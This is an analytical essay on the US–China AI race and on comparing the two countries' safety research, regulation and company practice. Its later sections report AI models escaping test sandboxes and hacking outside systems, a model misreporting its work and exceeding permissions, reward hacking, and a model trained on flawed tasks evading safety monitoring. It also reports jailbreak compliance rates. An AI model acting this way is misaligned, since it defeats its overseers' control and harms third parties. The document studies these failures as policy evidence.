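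That stage may not stay detectable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, so sabotage could only delay superintelligence. If AI projects also became very good at resisting cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left. They still don't reject the idea, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell which path is more dangerous.

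Other researchers would rather make attacks less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make America's AI industry more resilient, drawing on the steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with restraint and assurances on both sides. These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only while each side's projects are easy to damage. A country that protects its data centres may be trying to survive an attack or preparing to win, and its rivals can't easily tell which.

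Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it became able to. They see two obstacles. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks severe today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. And the people who made the promise may change their minds or leave office. AI Frontiers cites Russia as a country that American assurances would not comfort. Patell and Guest agree that complete reassurance is probably impossible if a rival is certain that America is about to gain total superiority and wants to use it. But a real government would probably be unsure of both, and modest reassurance might be enough to stop it from attacking.

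### When only one side holds back

The best reply to all these warnings is that one country's restraint doesn't bind another. If the United States stopped and China did not, Americans would still be exposed to any disaster that a Chinese project caused, and would have no superintelligence of their own. RAND's study of the race as a prisoner's dilemma starts from the same concern, that slowing down could give the other side a decisive advantage.

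Katzke and Futerman work through a version of this reply themselves. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, because the 10 percent risk of losing control is lower than the 20 percent risk from China. If it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5 percent, it would hold back.

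Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs, which can be set out like this:

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After their objections | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone, because it may not bring domination, and of a mutual race, because of the dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer the better choice in every case. That is true, because by these numbers a country does equally well either way when its rival holds back (3 against 3). But it does better by racing when its rival races (1 against 0), so it would still do better to race if it saw any chance that its rival would.

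Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country can influence what its rival does. They argue that racing frightens the rival into racing too, while holding back gives a country time to negotiate or to threaten sabotage. With the numbers in the bottom row, holding back is the better choice if it reduces the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90 percent to below 60 percent. The payoffs are only meant to show an order of preference, so the exact fraction has no significance, but a supporter of restraint still has to show that the rival will respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic and doubt that a race has begun. Settling whether one has begun requires evidence about China.

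Katzke and Futerman's argument relies less on influence and more on trust. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. A country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that even highly imperfect inspections could prevent a race. However, the threshold is low because the example treats being left behind as only slightly worse than a mutual race. If being left behind were worth −15, the country would need to be at least two-thirds confident that its rival would hold back. Governments that regard domination by a rival as the worst possible outcome will want better evidence of restraint than they would need under the original numbers.

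Some people would hold back even if a rival were determined to race, because they think extinction is much worse than defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. Governments may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

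A country can take some precautions on its own. Rendall and colleagues observe that no country wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so whoever learns how to align one has a reason to tell everyone. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### The case for several powers

If MAIM worked, it would stop any country from pulling ahead. Wildeford and Delaney consider this a drawback because it would lock in today's balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. People who would rather several powers end up with advanced AI, a multipolar outcome, consider it a benefit.

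One of their reasons is that powers of similar strength can check one another. A government that used AI to threaten its neighbours would face others with AI of their own. As Amodei pointed out, this does less to stop a government from using AI against its own people.

Supporters also want to avoid a single point of failure. If one country has the only superintelligence, a hidden flaw in the system or a bad leader could cause a global disaster. If several countries have one, the others might contain the damage. But having several systems also makes a failure more likely. Suppose each power has an independent 10 percent chance of a disastrous failure. With three powers, the chance of at least one failure is about 27 percent. If the other two can contain a single failure but not a double one, they have to contain single failures more than 70 percent of the time for three powers to be safer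 than one.

Nobody knows whether they could. It would depend on whether AI makes attack or defence easier, and a new biological weapon might do its damage before anyone could respond. The failures might not be independent either, since developers who copy a competitor's model may also copy its flaws.

The remaining reason is political. Countries with a share in advanced AI and its profits have something to lose if the common rules break down, so they have more reason than countries without a share to help with inspections or refuse business from a rule-breaker. But a larger number of powers makes agreement harder to reach and increases the danger of what Rendall and colleagues call the *unilateralist's curse*, in which each developer judges for itself whether a system is safe and the least cautious one decides what happens to everybody.

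Preferring that several powers build advanced AI, rather than one, doesn't remove the risk of a race. Three governments that want to be equals may hurry just as much as two that each want to win, particularly if they fear that one of the others will pull ahead. The preference is easiest to defend when the powers are already close, progress is gradual and none of them can use a small lead to dominate the others.

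### Middle powers

The United States and China need not be the only powers with advanced AI. Researchers at Oxford have drawn up a blueprint for middle powers to develop it jointly. These are countries such as Canada, France and Japan, which have money and scientists but fewer resources than the United States or China. Working together might give them a say in how the technology develops, instead of leaving them to choose between an American and a Chinese supplier.

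A joint project might also be harder to abuse. A president who controls a national superintelligence has to worry about domestic opponents, but the head of a multinational one would also need several governments' consent. If those governments placed the computers in different countries and required joint approval for important uses, no single member could easily take over. This would address Katzke and Futerman's worry about a handful of people being in charge, if the controls worked under pressure.

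A joint project could become another competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, moving from two evenly matched teams to three raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 75 percent when hostility between teams is highest. A joint project would reduce the number of racers only if it replaced national projects that its members would otherwise have started. It might do little harm if it stayed well behind the leaders and focused on safety, but then it would give its members less bargaining power.

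A project with staff from many countries would also struggle to keep secrets. Katzke and Futerman note that human error, bribery and blackmail can defeat even strict security, and a multinational staff gives foreign spies more people to approach. If members insisted on unanimous decisions, the project might also be slow in an emergency, which would be a serious fault if a dangerous system had to be shut down within hours. However, requiring unanimity would also make a reckless launch less likely.

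### Beijing's answer

In September 2026, China's foreign ministry and two state-run newspapers, China Daily and Global Times, combined parts of both positions in response to the American calls to slow AI development. They argued that the calls protect American dominance and that excluding China makes loss of control over AI more likely.

Whether a slowdown protects American dominance depends on its terms. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, roughly the gap that Wildeford and Delaney reported. If both countries freeze development, the Americans stay six months ahead for as long as the freeze lasts, and their companies can go on selling the better product. If both agree to a limit on ability that only the Americans have reached, China can catch up. If the Americans slow down alone, the gap shrinks. The accusation is therefore weak against a shared limit, reasonable against a freeze,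 and strongest against proposals that ask China to slow down while America keeps the best chips.

A country that is behind gains from rejecting any limit until it has caught up, so Beijing would benefit from accusing people who call for a slower pace of protecting American dominance, even if they were sincere. Many of those people work for companies that would profit from a lasting American lead, so each side has reasons to distrust the other's motives.

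The claim about exclusion has more support from people outside China. An agreement that leaves out one of the two main developers can't stop that developer from making a fatal mistake, and an excluded country has less opportunity to learn from others' safety work. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international AI safety forums as an important early step. But including China in discussions doesn't require giving it advanced chips or accepting its views on censorship. And if excluding China makes loss of control more likely, Beijing would also add to the danger by staying out of an agreement that offered it equal terms.

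## How far apart American and Chinese safety work is

In the invented examples above, one country's risk of catastrophe was ten percentage points lower than the other's, and the case for a sprint depended on that gap. Nobody has measured the real gap. The evidence is indirect: counts of safety papers, grades for companies, tests of whether models will help with crimes, and the two governments' rules. American researchers and companies are ahead, though a few companies account for much of the lead. But the Chinese government regulates AI more than the American government does.

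### Who does the research

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Brian Tse's Beijing group Concordia AI, found that Chinese researchers had written nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models over the previous six months. Eleven groups wrote a substantial share of them. Some researchers worked on making models unlearn dangerous knowledge. Others studied whether AI could help someone misuse biology or chemistry, or how to test a model for signs that it seeks power.

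Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026. By then the group's database included 50 to 60 papers a month. If Concordia AI chose papers in the same way throughout, Chinese output had more than tripled in two years. English-speaking countries started earlier, so their accumulated work is larger than a monthly comparison suggests. Its value depends on how quickly results go out of date, and some of the older results concern systems that nobody uses any more.

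American and Chinese safety researchers often study the same subjects. In October 2025, Chinese researchers published DeceptionBench, a set of tests for deceptive behaviour. The closest Western work is by Apollo Research in London. A Chinese paper from March 2026 examines the gap between a model's well-behaved answers and what it represents internally. This gap matters for alignment because a model could learn to give acceptable answers without acquiring acceptable aims.

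Chinese researchers are open about taking ideas from Western groups. When Tsinghua University in Beijing opened an AI safety hub in July 2026, speakers credited Apollo, METR and the British government's AI Security Institute on their slides, and said they wanted to be like the research centres Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, who was there, found the resemblance almost eerie. It suggests that Chinese researchers are mostly following a Western programme. They can still be good at the work, and may save time by skipping ideas that failed elsewhere.

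American and Chinese safety research differ more in their institutions than in their papers. American safety research grew out of small non-profits, where a few people with an unpopular idea could find one rich patron and pursue it for ten years. China has no such sector, and its safety researchers mostly work in universities. The host asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether people there compared their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. The professor said no, and asked if Americans really did. The professor said they didn't read *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of an AI race, either, because it was "too political". Other people in China do read it, and AI Frontiers found discussions of it with nearly 200,000 views on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

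Universities are good at problems that produce publishable results, but probably worse at supporting someone who thinks AI research is heading for disaster and has no experiment to prove it. A fair number of the people who founded the Western AI safety field fit that description.

The number of human researchers may also matter less in future. In an experiment that Import AI (2026) describes, a strong model had to learn from a weak teacher, a stand-in for humans supervising a machine cleverer than they are. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the performance gap in seven days. Copies of Claude closed 97 percent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The result may not carry over to harder questions, because many alignment problems lack the numerical score that this task had. But if more safety research becomes automated, a country's output will depend less on how long its professors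 have worked in the field and more on its chips and best models, which favours the United States for now. The experimenters also used Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the two countries' research is less separate than the paper counts imply.

### What the companies do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, test results and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts, including the dean of a Beijing safety institute, then graded each company in six areas. On the scale they used, an F is worth 0 and an A is worth 4. These are the results for the five American companies and the three Chinese ones:

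| | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
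| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last with 0.33 even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety, so strict laws at home evidently don't guarantee that a company will be careful.

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 1.33, which removes a little under half of the gap, though Cognitive Revolution's host claims that most of it would disappear. Google DeepMind accounts for much of the rest, because Meta and xAI together average only 0.99. Z.ai, a Chinese company, has a higher grade than xAI.

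Someone who makes the community argument can reply that averages don't matter, only which company builds advanced AI first. OpenAI and Anthropic lead in both capability and safety, so if an American company wins, it will probably be one with better grades. This is a good reply, but it replaces a claim about a country with a claim about two or three companies. Their grades are also low. In existential safety, the area closest to loss of control, the best grade was a D+, and nobody knows how much a D+ reduces the risk compared with an F.

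The grades depend heavily on what a company publishes. No Chinese company in the index has published a safety framework, a document that explains which dangers the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Alibaba and DeepSeek also didn't answer the survey, but that alone probably doesn't explain their grades, because Z.ai did answer and scored almost the same as Alibaba.

Some of the indicators suit Western companies better. The information-sharing grade, for example, takes account of reports to a process run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China. The Chinese companies did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI. That grade draws partly on standard tests that outsiders can run themselves. But the reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings owed more to China's regulations than to the companies' own initiative.

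Counts of published safety tests give a similar picture. In 2025, Anthropic counted 3 of 13 Chinese laboratories that had published safety evaluations, and found none that had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, the host of Cognitive Revolution said five of ten companies published evaluations. The two shares, 23 and 50 percent, are not directly comparable because the lists of companies differ. If the later ten included all three laboratories that Anthropic had counted as publishing, dropping smaller companies from the list would by itself have raised the share to 30 percent. The safest reading is that a few more companies now publish some evaluations.

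According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resembled those developers had made at an international summit in Seoul that year. Companies renewed and slightly extended these commitments in 2025, but DeepSeek did not join them. By then, no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. The leading American companies have published frameworks, though several have since weakened their promises to pause.

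Chinese companies may be leaving safety standards to the state. Cognitive Revolution's host thinks that both the companies and the state see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this "complete passivity". Their criticism is strongest for superintelligence. A regulator can write a standard for an existing product, but only the developer sees a new model during training, and a rule written a year later would come too late if the model was dangerous from its first day.

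One exception is the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier AI risks and published it in 2025 with test results. Concordia AI's newsletter has also covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the developers intended. The companies' work matters because they, unlike professors, decide what to train and release.

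### How the models behave

The most quoted comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. It tested R1-0528, a 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, on openly malicious requests using a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. According to Anthropic, the Chinese model complied with 94 percent of the requests and the American reference models with 8 percent.

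Only a very unfair test would produce a difference this large by accident. But the result covers one technique and one model that is now well over a year old. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American AI to win, and Anthropic, which cites the result, competes with DeepSeek.

Newer tests give similar results. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a group that tests how well models resist jailbreaks, finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to break, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still. Concordia AI's public risk monitor, which compares 47 models, ranks them in much the same order. Concordia is based in Beijing and has no obvious motive to make Chinese models look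 bad, so its ranking is stronger evidence than another American test would be.

However, refusing to help a criminal is different from being aligned with a developer's aims. If DeepSeek didn't put much effort into refusals, a model that explains how to break into a bank's computers may be doing nothing its developers tried to prevent. A model that refuses every such request could still deceive its developers about its own aims. Refusal tests mainly show how much effort a company has put into a known problem. They provide some evidence of how carefully the company would treat a harder problem, but very little evidence that it could solve it.

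Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. If that continues, the most quoted tests could show steady progress even though the danger most relevant to superintelligence has not fallen.

A case closer to loss of control came in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a *sandbox* (a closed environment for testing software) belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The article leaves open whether the bypass served some further goal or was only a shortcut to finishing the task. American agents had escaped a test environment in July, so this failure does not show a difference between the two countries.

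#### Open models and what a test measures

Many Chinese models are open-weight, which makes American and Chinese safety work harder to compare. American critics ask what the most malicious person could do with a downloaded model, while Chinese regulators mostly regulate the services companies build around models. A company can monitor what people ask for on its online service and cut them off, but it can't do this to someone running a downloaded copy. Few people can run the largest models at home, so the service matters more for ordinary users, but a terrorist group with money and computers could run its own copy.

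A refusal test on the bare model can therefore overstate the danger to the average Chinese user. It may also understate what a determined attacker can do, because anyone with the weights can remove whatever safeguards remain. Making DeepSeek's model refuse as often as Claude does would do little to stop such an attacker.

The host of Cognitive Revolution thinks Chinese officials are overlooking a risk of releasing models openly. The officials seem fairly comfortable with open release, partly because they believe they can undo it within China. They could pressure cloud companies, have the model taken off websites and perhaps find secret data centres by their electricity use. Other governments can't do that, so the release is permanent everywhere else, even if China might be able to reverse it at home. A biological weapon made abroad with a Chinese model could still reach China.

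In May 2026, Anthropic thought Chinese laboratories had begun to keep their best models private. In September, Concordia AI was still asking whether China could safely open-source its best models.

### What the governments require

China's main official statement on AI risk is a framework that government bodies have revised every year since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The first edition did not rule out future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a guiding principle.

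In September 2026 the Chinese national standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. Its preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction could go beyond what humans can foresee and control. American strategists expect the same recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence. The framework also calls innovation the first priority, so its warning isn't a proposal to slow down.

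The text describes machines that copy themselves and seek power, so the Communist Party's warnings about losing control of AI are hard to read as warnings about losing control of people, though some readers suspect that meaning. The Straits Times notes that an expert commentary on the regulator's website described the principle as a guard against threats to human survival. But political control is also part of the agenda. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the human rights group HRIC, cites research showing that officials have increasingly written political requirements into technical standards for generative AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the Chinese state's approach fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

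Chinese safety rules have different purposes, so a count of them can mislead. A rule that keeps a chatbot from criticising the Party does nothing to prevent people from losing control of AI. But it suggests that Chinese companies know how to make a model avoid a subject when the state insists. If so, their models' readiness to help with crimes probably reflects the companies' priorities more than an inability to prevent it, and the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models could close quickly if Beijing decided that it mattered.

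#### From principles to rules

The frameworks aren't binding. The Carnegie Endowment thought the 2025 edition might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the regulator has not hurried to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through these yearly updates.

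For AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, the preview seems to have been accurate. In May 2026 China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. It requires developers to get better at noticing, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and leaves the final decision with the user. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk, which appears to mean an agent acting outside its instructions rather than taking over the world. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse expects to be the first in the world.

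Over 350 people from more than 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards for AI safety at a meeting of the standards committee in Shanghai in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A report by the committee proposes eight more standards for agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report mostly covers leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next, but it also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to step in.

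The Chinese government can act quickly when a risk is already visible. In March 2026, after an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular, China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. According to AI Safety in China, the Ministry of State Security published a guide titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" a week later, and the phrase drew over a million views on a social network.

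China's record on more distant dangers is thinner. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans might lose control of AGI but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. But on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems. Officials may take the danger more seriously now that models have done something similar.

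#### Licences and laboratories

Chinese companies need permission to offer many AI services to the public. A provincial office and then the national regulator review each service, and companies talk to the regulator weekly and sometimes daily. In 2023, companies had to wait roughly six months to launch competitors to ChatGPT while officials wrote the standards. So the Chinese state has already held back its own AI industry, although it was mainly worried about what the chatbots would say. The American government has also intervened. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, using an export-control order rather than a licensing system for AI.

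The United States and Britain have an advantage in public testing. CAISI and the British institute test models themselves, including Chinese ones. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment dates to February 2025, describes itself as their Chinese counterpart. In Chinese, it is called a research network. Much of China's testing happens elsewhere, for instance at CAICT, a state think tank that invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI. If registration is voluntary, the companies with the worst models may not register.

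China also hasn't made a proposal like Anthropic's to place independent monitors inside AI companies. Under its standards, developers may hire outside assessors, and outsiders are expected to test and audit open models. Open weights help somewhat, since anyone can download a model and examine it without asking its developer. But outsiders get the weights only after release, when it's too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

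### Whether the experts disagree

Tse thinks that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. The published research supports his view that they recognize largely the same risks. The difference in ranking matters because two people can accept that AI might escape control and still disagree about whether to stop work over it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade above 10 percent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that can be governed through standards and state oversight.

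The best-known Chinese formula is the "45-degree line", which Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, proposed in 2024. It holds that on a graph of safety against capability, the two should rise equally. Chinese models are below the line today, and few people in the Chinese field dispute that. The idea is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for safety and capability. But unlike a list of forbidden outputs, it gives developers a reason to slow down when safety falls behind.

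Chinese researchers also mostly agree about what they want to build. The host of Cognitive Revolution says they firmly favour *corrigibility*, which means that a system lets people correct or stop it. They also want the system to reliably follow clear rules, he says. Some Western developers also try to give a model a good character, so that it behaves well where no rule applies. The host asked about a Confucian version of that approach but found nobody working on one. A professor told him that their generation were engineers who hadn't studied traditional philosophy.

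The preference for corrigibility partly supports the community argument and partly weakens it. A system that accepts correction is safer if its developers have made a mistake in its values. But it also obeys whoever controls it, which is what worries people who fear a permanent dictatorship.

### What is missing and what is only out of sight

A country may not do a particular kind of safety work, may do it without publishing it, or may publish it only in its own language. Comparisons written in English tend to count all three as failures, although they have different implications for how likely the country is to build AI safely.

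China appears to have no non-profit safety sector. The host spent two weeks in the country, spoke to many researchers, and found universities doing the safety work. A hidden non-profit sector is unlikely, because independent critics need to be visible to have any effect.

The missing company frameworks are harder to interpret. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai may have internal rules for dangerous models, and the Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements to respond to incidents and to limit the risks of using models inside the company. An unpublished rule can still protect people if the company follows it. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has such rules or follows them, and neither can a rival government deciding whether to slow down. Secrecy also removes a source of pressure, because nobody can hold a company to a promise they have never seen. Similarly,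 no Chinese laboratory had disclosed any weapons tests by 2025, which doesn't prove that none had run them, and a company might reasonably keep some of the details secret. But if a laboratory had tested Kimi K2.5 thoroughly and still released it with such weak refusals, that would hardly be more reassuring than if it hadn't tested the model.

Other work exists but is hard to find. At an event in Shanghai in July 2026, a speaker presented a way to locate hazardous abilities in a *mixture of experts*, a model made of many specialised parts of which only a few work on each question. According to the slides, users would be able to switch off or remove the harmful parts. The method resembles one that American researchers, working with Anthropic, had published that month. Cognitive Revolution's producers searched in English and Chinese and found no paper on the Shanghai method, so nobody else can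 yet check whether it works.

The opening of Tsinghua's safety hub was public, but the only written account the producers could find was the university's own, in Chinese. The government's position is much easier to find because the third edition of the framework includes a full English text.

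## Whether safety expertise changes what developers do

Safety researchers make AI safer only if the people who build it act on their advice, even when doing so is slow and expensive. American companies had several chances to do this in 2026. They halted training and cancelled a release, but their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and the US government refused to slow development.

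### What the companies stopped

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into outside systems during tests.

OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the break-in and because Astra, a forthcoming model, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

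Anthropic had paused work too, stopping some hacking tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which models work.

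In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI announced it on 23 October.

During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

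These decisions show that American companies sometimes let safety slow them down. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running it.

### Whether expertise was the reason

The August pauses are weak evidence for the community argument. A company with no safety researchers might also pause for two weeks after its product broke into another company's computers, if only because its lawyers insisted. Decisions a company makes before anyone outside it is harmed are better evidence, because someone inside had to recognise the danger.

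In February, Anthropic threw away three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training. Staff had noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and took this as a sign of reward hacking. They also changed the tasks where the model had learned the habit. A less experienced team might have thought the notes harmless.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to the tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features.

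Anthropic later tested whether such faults matter by training a model on 80 real sets of tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its closed environment, attacked other systems, and tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better in the same simulations.

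This is the most direct evidence that safety knowledge can change how a model behaves. However, it comes from the company that benefits from the conclusion, and the test model was given a much higher concentration of bad tasks than an ordinary model would get. The evidence also can't show how many accidents the April freeze prevented.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra also supports the community argument, since OpenAI acted on its own tests. But a company has commercial reasons not to sell a product that lies to customers about its work. The evidence would be stronger if a company gave up a model that customers would have been happy with.

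### The dropped promise and the employees' letter

Also in February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes Anthropic's caution depend on how close its rivals are. A defender can argue that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone if a careless one overtakes it. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers give up the most safety when the race is close. If the company with the best safety grades can't promise to stop in a close race, its country's expertise may make the least difference when the danger is greatest.

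Anthropic's behaviour over the following months was better than the weakened policy suggested, but hard to follow from outside. On 14 August it said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its pause of higher-risk training was probably already under way. The statement and the pause are compatible because Anthropic had stopped only certain kinds of training. Anyone who judged the two companies by their public statements that week would have thought only OpenAI had stopped anything.

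Employees also put pressure on their companies. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination on the speed of development, launched with more than 1,100 signatures from AI company employees. The signatories included some of Anthropic's senior leaders, so concern about safety extends beyond a few specialists without influence.

Signing was easy, however, because the letter called for coordination and did not commit the signatories' employers to slow down alone. Anthropic similarly says that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that government and industry should create a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing everyone. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether those standards are voluntary or mandatory.

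Staff can also influence a developer by threatening to leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it hadn't paused. This gives an advantage to a country with many safety-minded engineers, because its companies need them. But people who leave can no longer object from inside, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people with safety roles had all recently left.

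### What went wrong anyway

The July attack on Hugging Face happened partly because the models were capable enough to find a previously unknown software flaw and use it to get out. But OpenAI had also left gaps in its monitoring, which focused on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

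Anthropic's cases required less ingenuity from the models. The company eventually found four, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake, an error that expertise in alignment does not necessarily prevent. Anthropic had relied largely on the lack of internet access as a barrier, and for most tests it checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

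The models' behaviour was also a problem. Anthropic first said they had attacked real targets because they thought everything was a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation, which found that the models had tended to misread evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that the problem was this serious.

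That is an embarrassing record for one of the best safety teams in the industry. But less expert investigators might have accepted the first explanation, which was more favorable to the company. Anthropic changed its mind after it reran parts of the tests with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It then built a simulation of the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The company learned something and improved its models, but not enough to make them safe without other protection.

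Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged some training tasks as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags, and models kept learning from those tasks. The community argument has to overcome a larger version of this problem, because a developer can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to act on it.

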